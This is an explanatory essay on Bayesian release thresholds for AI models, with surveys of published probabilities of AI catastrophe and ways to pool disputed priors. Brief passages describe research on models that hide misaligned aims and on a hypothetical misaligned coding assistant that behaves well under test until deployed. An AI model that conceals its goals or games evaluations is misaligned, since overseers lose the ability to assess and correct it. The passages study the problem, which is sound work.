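# Decision thresholds for AI danger when the prior probability is disputed

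## Why does a danger threshold depend on a prior probability?

A danger threshold is the strength of evidence above which it is better for an evaluator to treat an AI system as dangerous than as safe. The idea is part of Bayesian decision theory, in which the best act depends on the probability of each state of the world and the harm each mistake would do. Engineers use similar thresholds to decide whether a radar return is a target, and physicians use them to decide whether to treat a patient. In AI, the typical case is a company that must release or withhold a new model after an evaluator has run one test on it and got an ambiguous result.

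Companies now face this choice in public. In September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had said in a risk report that it did not plan to release an internal model it calls "Model 2". In the same report, it raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). People inside the companies disagree about where to set the threshold. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely.

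Tests rarely settle whether a model is dangerous, because a clean result can have more than one explanation. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, which concerns models that hide misaligned aims, calls the disappearance of visible bad behavior "ambiguous" because the model may have improved or may have learned to hide better. So the evaluator also has to ask how probable danger was before the test.

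### The quantities, with numbers

Suppose that before running the test, the evaluator assigned a prior probability of 10% to this model being dangerous. The arithmetic is easier in odds, meaning a probability divided by one minus that probability, so 10% becomes 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

The test result changes the probability of danger through the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is dangerous divided by its probability if the system is safe. If the ratio is 0.37, a dangerous system would produce this result about a third as often as a safe one, so the result is mild evidence that the system is safe.

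A test's likelihood ratio depends on both its hit rate, which is the share of dangerous models it catches, and how often it flags safe ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, illustrates this with red-teaming campaigns, which are organized attempts to make a model misbehave. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, its failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which is good evidence that the model is safe. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, with the same hit rate, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, and the evaluator learns very little from a failure.

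Bayes' rule in odds form combines the two numbers:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior is the probability of danger after accounting for the evidence. Here the posterior odds are 0.11 × 0.37 = 0.041, which is a probability of 3.9%.

The decision also depends on the cost ratio, which is the cost of missing a danger divided by the cost of a false alarm. Suppose it is 50, so that releasing one dangerous model is as bad as withholding fifty safe ones. With a 0.039 probability of danger, releasing the model has an expected cost of 0.039 × 50, or about 2, compared with about 1 for withholding it. The evaluator should therefore withhold the model, even though the test result favored safety and the model is very probably safe.

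### The rule

The general rule takes a few lines. Write p for the prior and R for the cost ratio, and let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost R. For any test result x, write f₁(x) for how probable the result is from a dangerous system and f₀(x) for how probable it is from a safe one. (For a continuous score these are probability densities.)

Withholding at x does harm only if the system is safe, so it contributes (1 − p) × f₀(x) to the expected cost. Releasing at x does harm only if the system is dangerous, and contributes p × f₁(x) × R. Withholding is cheaper when the second amount is larger than the first. Divide both sides by f₀(x) and by pR, and the condition becomes:

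f₁(x)/f₀(x) > (1 − p)/(pR)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, and the right side is the threshold. Nowak (2011), in *Introduction to Detection Theory*, explains why no other rule does better. The total expected loss is a sum over all possible results, so choosing the act with the lower expected loss at each result minimizes the sum.

In the evaluator's case the threshold is 0.9/(0.1 × 50), or 0.18. The observed ratio of 0.37 exceeds it, hence the decision to withhold.

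The costs determine how much danger to tolerate. The evaluator should withhold the model whenever the posterior odds of danger exceed 1/R, which is 0.02 in this case, and that limit is the same for everyone who accepts the cost ratio. But a test supplies only a likelihood ratio, so the evaluator also needs a prior to calculate the posterior odds. With prior odds of 0.11, the evidence must shrink the odds by a factor of 5.6 before release makes sense. A colleague with half those prior odds needs only half that factor. The two can therefore agree about every detail of the test and about the costs, reason correctly, and still make opposite decisions about the same model.

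The formula simplifies by assuming that correct decisions cause no loss. In Nowak's fuller version, the top of the cost ratio is the extra loss from releasing a dangerous system rather than withholding it, and the bottom is the extra loss from withholding a safe one rather than releasing it. This matters for AI because companies use their models internally before anyone else does. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. If a dangerous model that stays inside the company still does harm worth 20, withholding it prevents only 30 of the 50 that release would cause, and the cost ratio drops to 30.

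### With no test at all

If there is no evidence, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the rule reduces to a comparison between the prior and a fixed number. Withhold when

p > 1/(1 + R)

This is the break-even probability. At a cost ratio of 50, it is 1/51, or just under 2%. An evaluator with a 10% prior should therefore withhold unless reassuring evidence lowers the probability below that threshold.

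Physicians have had this formula for decades. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the version that Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived for treatment decisions, under which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. B/H corresponds to the cost ratio. The formula gives the threshold a doctor should use for given values of B and H, but it describes doctors' actual behavior poorly. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that its thresholds often look implausibly far from those seen in practice.

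Pauker and Kassirer then asked when a test is worth running. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives a probability below which the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth its risks only between these two probabilities, because outside that range the result would not justify changing the plan.

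### A running example

All of this can be computed for an artificial test that gives each system a score. The scores of safe and dangerous systems both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation 1, but the mean is 0 for safe systems and 2 for dangerous ones. The curves overlap considerably, and a score of 1 is equally likely from either kind of system. A false alarm carries a loss of 1, a miss a loss of 50, and a correct call a loss of 0.

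For two such curves the likelihood ratio at score x works out to e^(2x − 2). The evaluator from earlier had seen a score of 0.5, which gives e^(−1), or 0.37. Setting the ratio equal to the threshold and taking logarithms gives the best cut-off:

cut-off = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − p)/(50p)]

The evaluator withholds any system that scores above this threshold and releases the rest. *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (2024), a set of lecture notes, does the same calculation for a radio receiver whose two signals have means of −1 and 1. If the noise is unit noise and both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is half the logarithm of the ratio of the two priors. This is the formula above with the scale shifted by one and the 50 removed.

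At a prior of 10%, the logarithm of 0.18 is −1.71, and the cut-off is 0.14. The expected loss from this policy is the sum of its error rates, each multiplied by the prior probability of the case in which that error can occur and by the loss the error causes (Lockhart, 2001, *Hypothesis Testing and Decision Theory*). The table compares the best cut-off with some cruder policies.

| Policy, at a prior of 10% | Safe systems withheld | Dangerous systems released | Expected cost per system |
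|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0% | 100% | 5.00 |
| Withhold everything | 100% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Withhold above 1 | 16% | 16% | 0.94 |
| Withhold above 0.14 | 44% | 3% | 0.56 |

The cut-off of 1 is slightly worse than ignoring the test and withholding every system, even though it seems a natural choice because it is halfway between the two means. The best policy withholds 44% of safe systems. This high rate follows from the test, a prior of 10% and a cost ratio of 50, so anyone who objects to it has to dispute at least one of the three.

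### How much a real test can move the odds

Real tests are often much weaker than the artificial one. Kaur applies the same threshold rule to safety benchmarks, which are fixed lists of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. One calculation compares a model that answers harmfully on 0.1% of prompts with a safer model that does so on 0.05%. For a benchmark of 520 prompts, the likelihood ratio is 0.77 if there are no harmful answers and 1.54 if there is exactly one.

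With the evaluator's 10% prior and cost ratio of 50, a result with no harmful answers lowers the probability of danger to 7.9%, and one harmful answer raises it to 14.6%. Both figures are far above the 2% break-even probability. Since no harmful answers is the best possible result, no outcome could justify release, and running the benchmark would be useless for this decision. Reaching the break-even probability would require a ratio of 0.18, which would take about 3,430 prompts without a harmful answer.

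Kaur's example starts from even odds and a cost ratio of 100, which puts the threshold at 0.01. If the riskier model answers harmfully on 1% of prompts and the safer model does so half as often, 915 prompts without a harmful answer are enough. If the riskier model's rate is 0.01% and the safer model's is still half that, the evaluator needs 92,097. Kaur wants companies to publish the prior odds and cost ratio behind any threshold they use, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a clean result was good enough.

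All this assumes that the evaluator knows how a dangerous system behaves under test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows why that assumption matters, using a hypothetical coding assistant with a 50% prior probability of being misaligned and 1,000 tests that find nothing wrong. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code on 1% of tasks, at random, the clean record cuts the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can tell a test from real work and behaves well until it is deployed, it passes all 1,000 tests just as an aligned one would. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability of misalignment is still 50%. The less the evaluator can trust the tests, the more the decision depends on the prior.

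### World-level and system-level priors

The p in these formulas is the system-level prior, which is the probability, before any testing, that one particular system is dangerous. Almost all the published figures, which range from well under 1% to over 50%, are world-level priors, or probabilities that AI causes some stated catastrophe by some stated date. They can't be used directly as p.

Very different risks per system can produce nearly the same world-level probability of catastrophe. Suppose companies release 100 systems before the date in question, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous and causing the catastrophe. The world-level probability is then about 9.5%. A single release with a 10% chance gives nearly the same figure, although the risk from that system is a hundred times greater. The world-level probability can also be low when many systems are dangerous.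 A forecaster might expect many new models to be dangerous but report a low probability because they trust companies to catch nearly all of them. An evaluator who used that low probability to justify skipping the precautions would undermine the forecast, which assumes the precautions are taken.

A threshold calculation can also count the same outcome twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe how this happens in medicine when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot. The outcome is then counted once in the probability of disease and again in the harm of leaving it untreated. World-level figures can lead to the same mistake, because the catastrophe is part of what they measure. For a release threshold, "dangerous" has to describe the system itself, for instance that it would pursue harmful goals if deployed. The chance that such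 a system does serious damage should be counted in the expected harm of a miss.

Priors for whole AI systems do exist, but they are mostly stated in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argues in an order that closely follows Bayes' rule. It begins with "prior expectations" that any model trained under the company's current practices is "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. It bases these on the wide use of earlier models without warning signs, the lack of much incentive toward such goals in training, and the difficulty researchers had in making misalignment coherent or subtle when they tried to produce it on purpose. The report then presents its evidence, an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 that found no such goals. Finally, it argues that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals, which implies that a dangerous model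 would probably have failed the assessment.

The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed the case and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been publicly deployed for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is useful, but an evaluator deciding whether to release a model doesn't have it yet.

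Later reports keep the same pattern. Anthropic's (2026) April risk update on Claude Mythos Preview opens its evidence with a section on "background expectations". The August report breaks the risk from two named models into separate factors. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarizes the ratings for those factors, which are mostly phrases such as "low" and "somewhat low". Such phrases are hard to compare with a threshold. "Relatively unlikely" could reasonably mean 1% or 20%, and at a cost ratio of 50, a 1% probability would justify releasing an untested model but a 20% probability would not.

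## What probabilities of AI danger have been published?

Many world-level priors have been published, usually as numbers rather than the verbal ratings found in company risk reports. People in the AI industry call such a number p(doom), the probability of doom, though they don't agree on what doom is. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The published figures also have different deadlines, or none, and some assume a particular course of events before the deadline, so one person's 5% can be compatible with another's 50%.

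### The 2022 tournament

Many of the probabilities still cited come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June through October 2022. Some of its 169 forecasters were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organizers wanted the two groups to share what they knew and try to change each other's minds. They paid bonuses for writing persuasive rationales and correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

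The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. For extinction by 2050, the medians were 0.03% and 1.1%. The relative gap was largest for extinction by 2030, where the medians were 0.0001% and 0.02%, making the experts' figure 200 times as high.

Individuals within each group were much further apart. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered the question about 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. The 29 AI experts were somewhat closer together, but even without two outliers, their answers were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. These forecasts all predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of how people disagreed in 2022 than of what they would say now.

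### Surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. The question set no deadline, and it included permanent disempowerment even if nobody dies.

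AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the result against the criticism that it depended on the question's wording. The survey put four versions of the question to different researchers, and the median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth.

Some researchers reject the framing of all the versions. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined because many seemed to come from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. If other skeptics declined for the same reason, 5% is too high an estimate of what the field believes.

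In a newer survey of AI researchers, reported in November 2026, more than half of the respondents favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This finding is about policy and can't be converted into a prior. If a catastrophe would be 50 times as bad as an unnecessary slowdown, people would have reason to want a slowdown whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 3% or 60%.

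### Current expert forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. In Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe well short of extinction. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines this catastrophe as one that AI directly causes and that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths.

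The median expert gave this a probability of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The panel also answered under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and the medians were 0.08%, 1% and 2% for the same three dates. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, and the medians were 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes the increase from the slow to the rapid scenario as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 median increases more than twelvefold.

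Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach 10% of the population. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead to protective rules, so if they gave a low probability, they were already assuming those rules would be in place.

A panel run by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative produced much higher figures. Its 272 experts, from 37 countries, used the Delphi method: they answered anonymously over several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing their peers' reasoning. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The highest figure in Scribner's chart of the results is 21.5%, for dangerous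 AI capabilities, assuming business continues on its current path. But "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

### Forecasts by AI models

The institute also collects forecasts from AI models. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) reports the median forecast of four of the most capable models, each from a different family. On September 10, 2026, the median probability of a global catastrophe with AI as its proximate cause was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). A catastrophe again means the death of at least 10% of the population. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

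The models' medians are higher than the LEAP experts' by a factor of about 1.6 for 2030, 3 for 2050 and 2.5 for 2100. The models' estimates also depend on how fast AI improves. Their probabilities of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a median factor of 1.42 across the four models, conditional on AI capabilities in six months being at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The headline answer was 10%. The models share much of their training text, so their answers aren't independent.

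### Individuals

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. The statement followed a colleague's resignation over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). His estimate is more precise than most because it includes both an event and a deadline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but then paraphrases the estimate as a greater than 10% chance by 2030, which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

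Other researchers gave their own assessments around the same time. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, a longtime safety researcher, gave no number but sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

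The most extreme estimates are older. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put p(doom) at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any number a wild guess but says doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In 2021, David Thorstad, a philosopher who is skeptical about existential risk from AI, estimated the probability at 0.00002% by 2070. Geoffrey Hinton gave CNN an estimate of 10% to 20% in August 2026, and said in the same interview that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

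People quote the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for two different events. The Forecasting Research Institute describes it as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, and links to an Axios article from September 2025. Scribner, who writes for Axios, gives it as a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Press reports from September 2025 support the broader reading. Amodei was answering a question about p(doom), and put 25% on things going really badly. That could happen without everyone dying, so his figure isn't directly comparable with the tournament's 3% for extinction.

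### The estimates side by side

Figures for groups are medians unless the table says otherwise.

| Who and when | Event | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | None | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
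| MIT panel, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable social damage, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | Current path continues | 21.5% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | None | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | Same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
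| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | Same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | 62% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | None | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |
| 241 AI models, November 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | 10% (headline figure) |
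| Thorstad, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2070 | None | 0.00002% |
| LeCun | "Doom" | None | None | Far below nuclear holocaust |
| Hinton, August 2026 | "Doom" | None | None | 10–20% |
| Musk | "Doom" | None | None | About 20% |
| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go really badly | None | None | 25% |
| Nanda, September 2026 | Extinction | None | None | At least 10% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None | Over 10% |
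| Irving | Extinction | None | None | About 50% |
| Williams, September 2026 | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Yampolskiy | "Doom" | None | None | 99.99% |

### How much of the range comes from the questions

Much of the variation in published probabilities comes from differences in the questions, most clearly in the severity of the event. In one LEAP wave, the median expert gave 62% to an AI-driven event by 2050 that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and 2% to one that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year, a 31-fold difference. The tournament's questions about risks from all causes together show a similar effect. The median expert gave 20% to catastrophe by 2100 and 6% to extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

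Severity also explains most of the roughly 70-fold gap between the MIT panel's 21.5% by 2030 and LEAP's 0.3%. LEAP's smaller harm event has the same $100 billion threshold as the MIT definition, and the LEAP experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, happens by 2031. Multiplying that by their 62% probability that it happens at all gives about 15%, which is fairly close to the MIT panel's figure. Multiplying medians is a rough method, though, and the two definitions still differ on deaths.

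Published probabilities can also differ because they assume different conditions. Williams's 70% applies to a world without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Suppose somebody accepts that figure, thinks there is an 80% chance of at least one of these, and believes that either would cut the risk to 5%. Their unconditional probability is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 5%, or 18%. They could report either 18% or 70%, depending on whether the question assumes that there is no regulation or slowdown.

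The format of the answer can also change the result. In a survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave probabilities of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The odds version also included examples of very unlikely events, so the format may not explain the whole difference. An employee of the institute, commenting under the tournament announcement, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's forecasters, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. Another commenter replied that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still matter a lot.

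Answers also depend on who is asked, even when the wording barely changes. At a public event at Harvard University, organizers asked the audience an adapted version of AI Impacts' question. The median answer was in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend. This isn't a clean comparison of two populations, because the event's question added a parenthetical about "unimpeded" development and offered ranges to choose from, and the event took place more than two years after the original survey.

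Different questions can hide a disagreement as well as create one. Hubinger's 10% by 2036 is at least five times the median LEAP expert's probability for the same ten years, because that expert gives 2% by 2050 and the probability by 2036 can't be higher. The gap looks smaller if Hubinger's figure is compared with the LEAP experts' 5%, which is for 2100. Hubinger's figure is also for a worse event, the death of everyone, while the LEAP question requires the death of only a tenth of people. Nanda's figure is almost the same as Hubinger's, but it has no deadline, so nobody can tell whether the two agree.

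When groups estimate the unconditional probability of the same event by 2100, their medians are within about a factor of ten of each other. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median is 5% among LEAP's experts and 12.3% among AIRO's models. For extinction by 2100, the medians of the tournament's two groups were 0.38% and 3%. The same two groups differed more for nearer deadlines, by a factor of about 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030. Better-matched questions would also do little to reduce the disagreement between individuals, because the tournament's superforecasters gave answers 100 billion times apart to the same question. The disagreement went beyond a few eccentric answers near zero. When the institute later brought together skeptics and worried forecasters to work through their differences, the two groups' final medians were 0.12% and 20%.

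## Which published estimates should count as credible?

The forecasters still disagreed after months of discussion, so an evaluator who wants to use their estimates has to decide which ones to take seriously. The evaluator can average them into a single prior, or can keep a credal set, which is the set of all the probabilities the evaluator considers credible, and work out the best decision under each.

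The term "credal set" comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who thought that a person thinking perfectly clearly might still decline to give a number because the evidence doesn't support any particular one. Peter Walley, a statistician who extended the theory, held that with very little information, no amount of careful reasoning will reveal a single reasonable act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the problem with a coin. Someone who has watched it land heads in half of a hundred tosses and someone who knows nothing about it may both say 50%, but only the first has much reason to. With credal sets, they can give different answers. The first person's set contains only 50%, while the second's might contain every probability from 0 to 100%.

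Levi also used sets of probabilities for groups whose members disagree, as they usually do about AI. If one member of a release committee says 0.1% and another says 20%, the average is about 10%, which neither believes. Averaging can also undo a point everyone agrees on. Suppose two evaluators agree that the dangers of two companies' models are independent, but one gives each model a 1/3 chance of being dangerous and the other gives each 2/3. The average for each model is 1/2, so if the dangers were independent, the chance that both models are dangerous would be 1/4. But averaging the evaluators' own figures for that event, 1/9 and 4/9, gives 5/18.

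The committee's problem is harder if its members also dispute the cost ratio. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish showed in 1989 that when people differ in both their probabilities and their values, no compromise between them can preserve every preference they share.

### What averaging does to the numbers

A decision-maker sometimes needs a single number, and then the kind of average matters. Five answers to the 2022 tournament's question about extinction caused by AI by 2100 can serve as an example. The AI experts' lower quartile, median and upper quartile were 0.25%, 3% and 12%, and the superforecasters' median and upper quartile were 0.38% and 1%. A sixth figure, the superforecasters' lower quartile, was almost zero. The quartiles appear in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by the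 computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who think governments shouldn't rely on such figures at all.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the five probabilities divided by five. To get the geometric mean, we convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds together, take the fifth root and convert back to a probability. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, or "log odds". The median is the middle value.

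| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25%, 0.38%, 1%, 3%, 12% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 1% |
| Same, but the lowest is one in a billion | 3.3% | 0.07% | 1% |
| Same as the first row, but the highest is 90% | 18.9% | 3.0% | 1% |

Suppose the first row held system-level priors for an untested model. At a cost ratio of 50, the break-even probability is just under 2%. The arithmetic mean is above that threshold, which supports withholding the model, while the other two averages are below it, which supports release. A committee could therefore reverse its decision by changing its averaging method, even if no member's estimate of the risk changed.

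The online post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean when one expert is right but nobody knows which. This fits a release decision well, because if each of the five estimates has a one-in-five chance of being right, the expected cost of releasing the model is exactly the arithmetic mean times the cost ratio. The post also objects that a single unreliable source can move a geometric mean without limit. In the second row of the table, one person's switch from 0.25% to one in a billion cuts the geometric mean by a factor of about 19.

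Several commenters on the post disagreed. One imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. Another commenter simulated experts who all watch the same stream of evidence but stop at different times. The geometric mean did better there, because the experts with extreme forecasts had usually seen more evidence. The geometric mean also has the advantage that, if everyone accepts the same likelihood ratio for a test, they get the same result whether they pool their priors and then update by Bayes' rule or update first and then pool.

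So the right average depends on why people disagree. The geometric mean makes sense if forecasters with extreme views know something the others don't. The tournament shows little sign of this, since participants had months to share what they knew and few changed their minds. The arithmetic mean therefore seems the better single number for a release decision, but it depends heavily on the most worried people. In the first row, the 12% estimate makes up almost three quarters of the total.

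Pooling can mislead even more when forecasters multiply the probabilities of several steps, such as companies building very powerful AI, the AI having harmful goals, and people failing to stop it. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and an optimist gives each a 30% chance while a pessimist gives each 90%. The optimist's overall estimate is 0.07% and the pessimist's is 53%, so their arithmetic mean is about 27%. An analyst might instead pick one of the two people at random for each step and use that person's figure. About two thirds of the possible combinations then give a risk below 3%, and the median is about 2%.

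This would be a reasonable way to pool the estimates if people's opinions about the steps were unrelated. But someone who trusts engineers to fix problems in time will probably be optimistic about most of the steps. Mixing the answers then creates imaginary forecasters with moderate views and gives almost no weight to the two real ones. An evaluator who uses step-by-step estimates should keep each person's answers together.

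### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

An evaluator who uses a credal set doesn't have to choose how to average the estimates, but the result depends on which probabilities the evaluator includes. If the set includes every probability from 0 to 1, the prior odds range from zero to infinity. Multiplying them by any likelihood ratio leaves that range unchanged, so no test result could help the evaluator decide. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

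Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and thought that slightly narrower sets could still give reasonable results. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines the problem for the view that a set should include every probability function compatible with the evidence. This requirement is less modest than it sounds, because it is hard to name a probability of AI catastrophe that the evidence rules out.

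Admitting every published estimate is nearly as bad. If Thorstad's 0.00002% and Yampolskiy's 99.99% were system-level priors, then at a cost ratio of 50 the evaluator would need a test result 500,000 times as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one for release to be the better choice under both priors.

The opposite mistake is to exclude people until only one's own opinion is left. An evaluator who believes the risk is about 15% could leave out superforecasters because they aren't AI specialists, executives because they have money at stake, and anyone above 50% as an extremist. Each exclusion sounds defensible, but the evaluator learns nothing from the estimates that remain. Evaluators can partly guard against this by choosing the rules before checking whom they exclude.

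### Rules for setting the bounds

The easiest rule to defend admits only estimates of the same event, by the same date and under the same conditions, because admission then doesn't depend on whether an estimate is high or low. This rule excludes many of the best-known individual figures, including Hinton's, Musk's and Irving's, which have no deadline. The evaluator can still use some estimates of other events as lower bounds. Hubinger's figure for extinction within ten years implies a probability of more than 10% that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. Combined with the LEAP experts' median of 2% and the AI models' 1.5% to 7.5% for that event, it gives a credal set from 1.5% to at least 10%.

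The evaluator can also require each person's answers to be coherent. Extinction can't be more probable than the death of a tenth of humanity, and a catastrophe by 2050 can't be more probable than the same catastrophe by 2100. This rule removes careless answers but does little to narrow the range, since either 0.00002% or 99.99% can belong to a coherent set of beliefs.

It makes sense to exclude 0 and 1, because someone who starts at 0 would stay there whatever the evidence. But a set that contains every probability strictly between 0 and 1 still produces belief inertia and is just as useless as one that includes them, so the bounds have to be definite numbers some distance from 0 and 1.

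Trimming by quantile gives a range that depends on whom the tournament's organizers invited, and in what proportions. Keeping the middle half of the estimates gives a range of 0.25% to 12% for the AI experts and almost zero to 1% for the superforecasters. The range may also narrow without any new evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that forecasters in later tournaments may start from the published medians and adjust them only slightly.

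Another problem is that the extremes of the range are sometimes more credible than the middle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* describes a proposal by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin to rank probabilities by reliability and keep those above some threshold. One of their examples is a tennis match in which you know that one player is far better than the other, but not which one. The most reliable probabilities that the first server wins are near 0 and near 1, and the least reliable is 50%. If AI systems turn out to be either easy or nearly impossible to control, the same applies to estimates of the danger, and trimming the extremes would remove the best ones.

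### Track records

If the most accurate forecasters gave similar answers about extinction, an evaluator could use their answers and ignore the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) checks whether they did, using the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by then.

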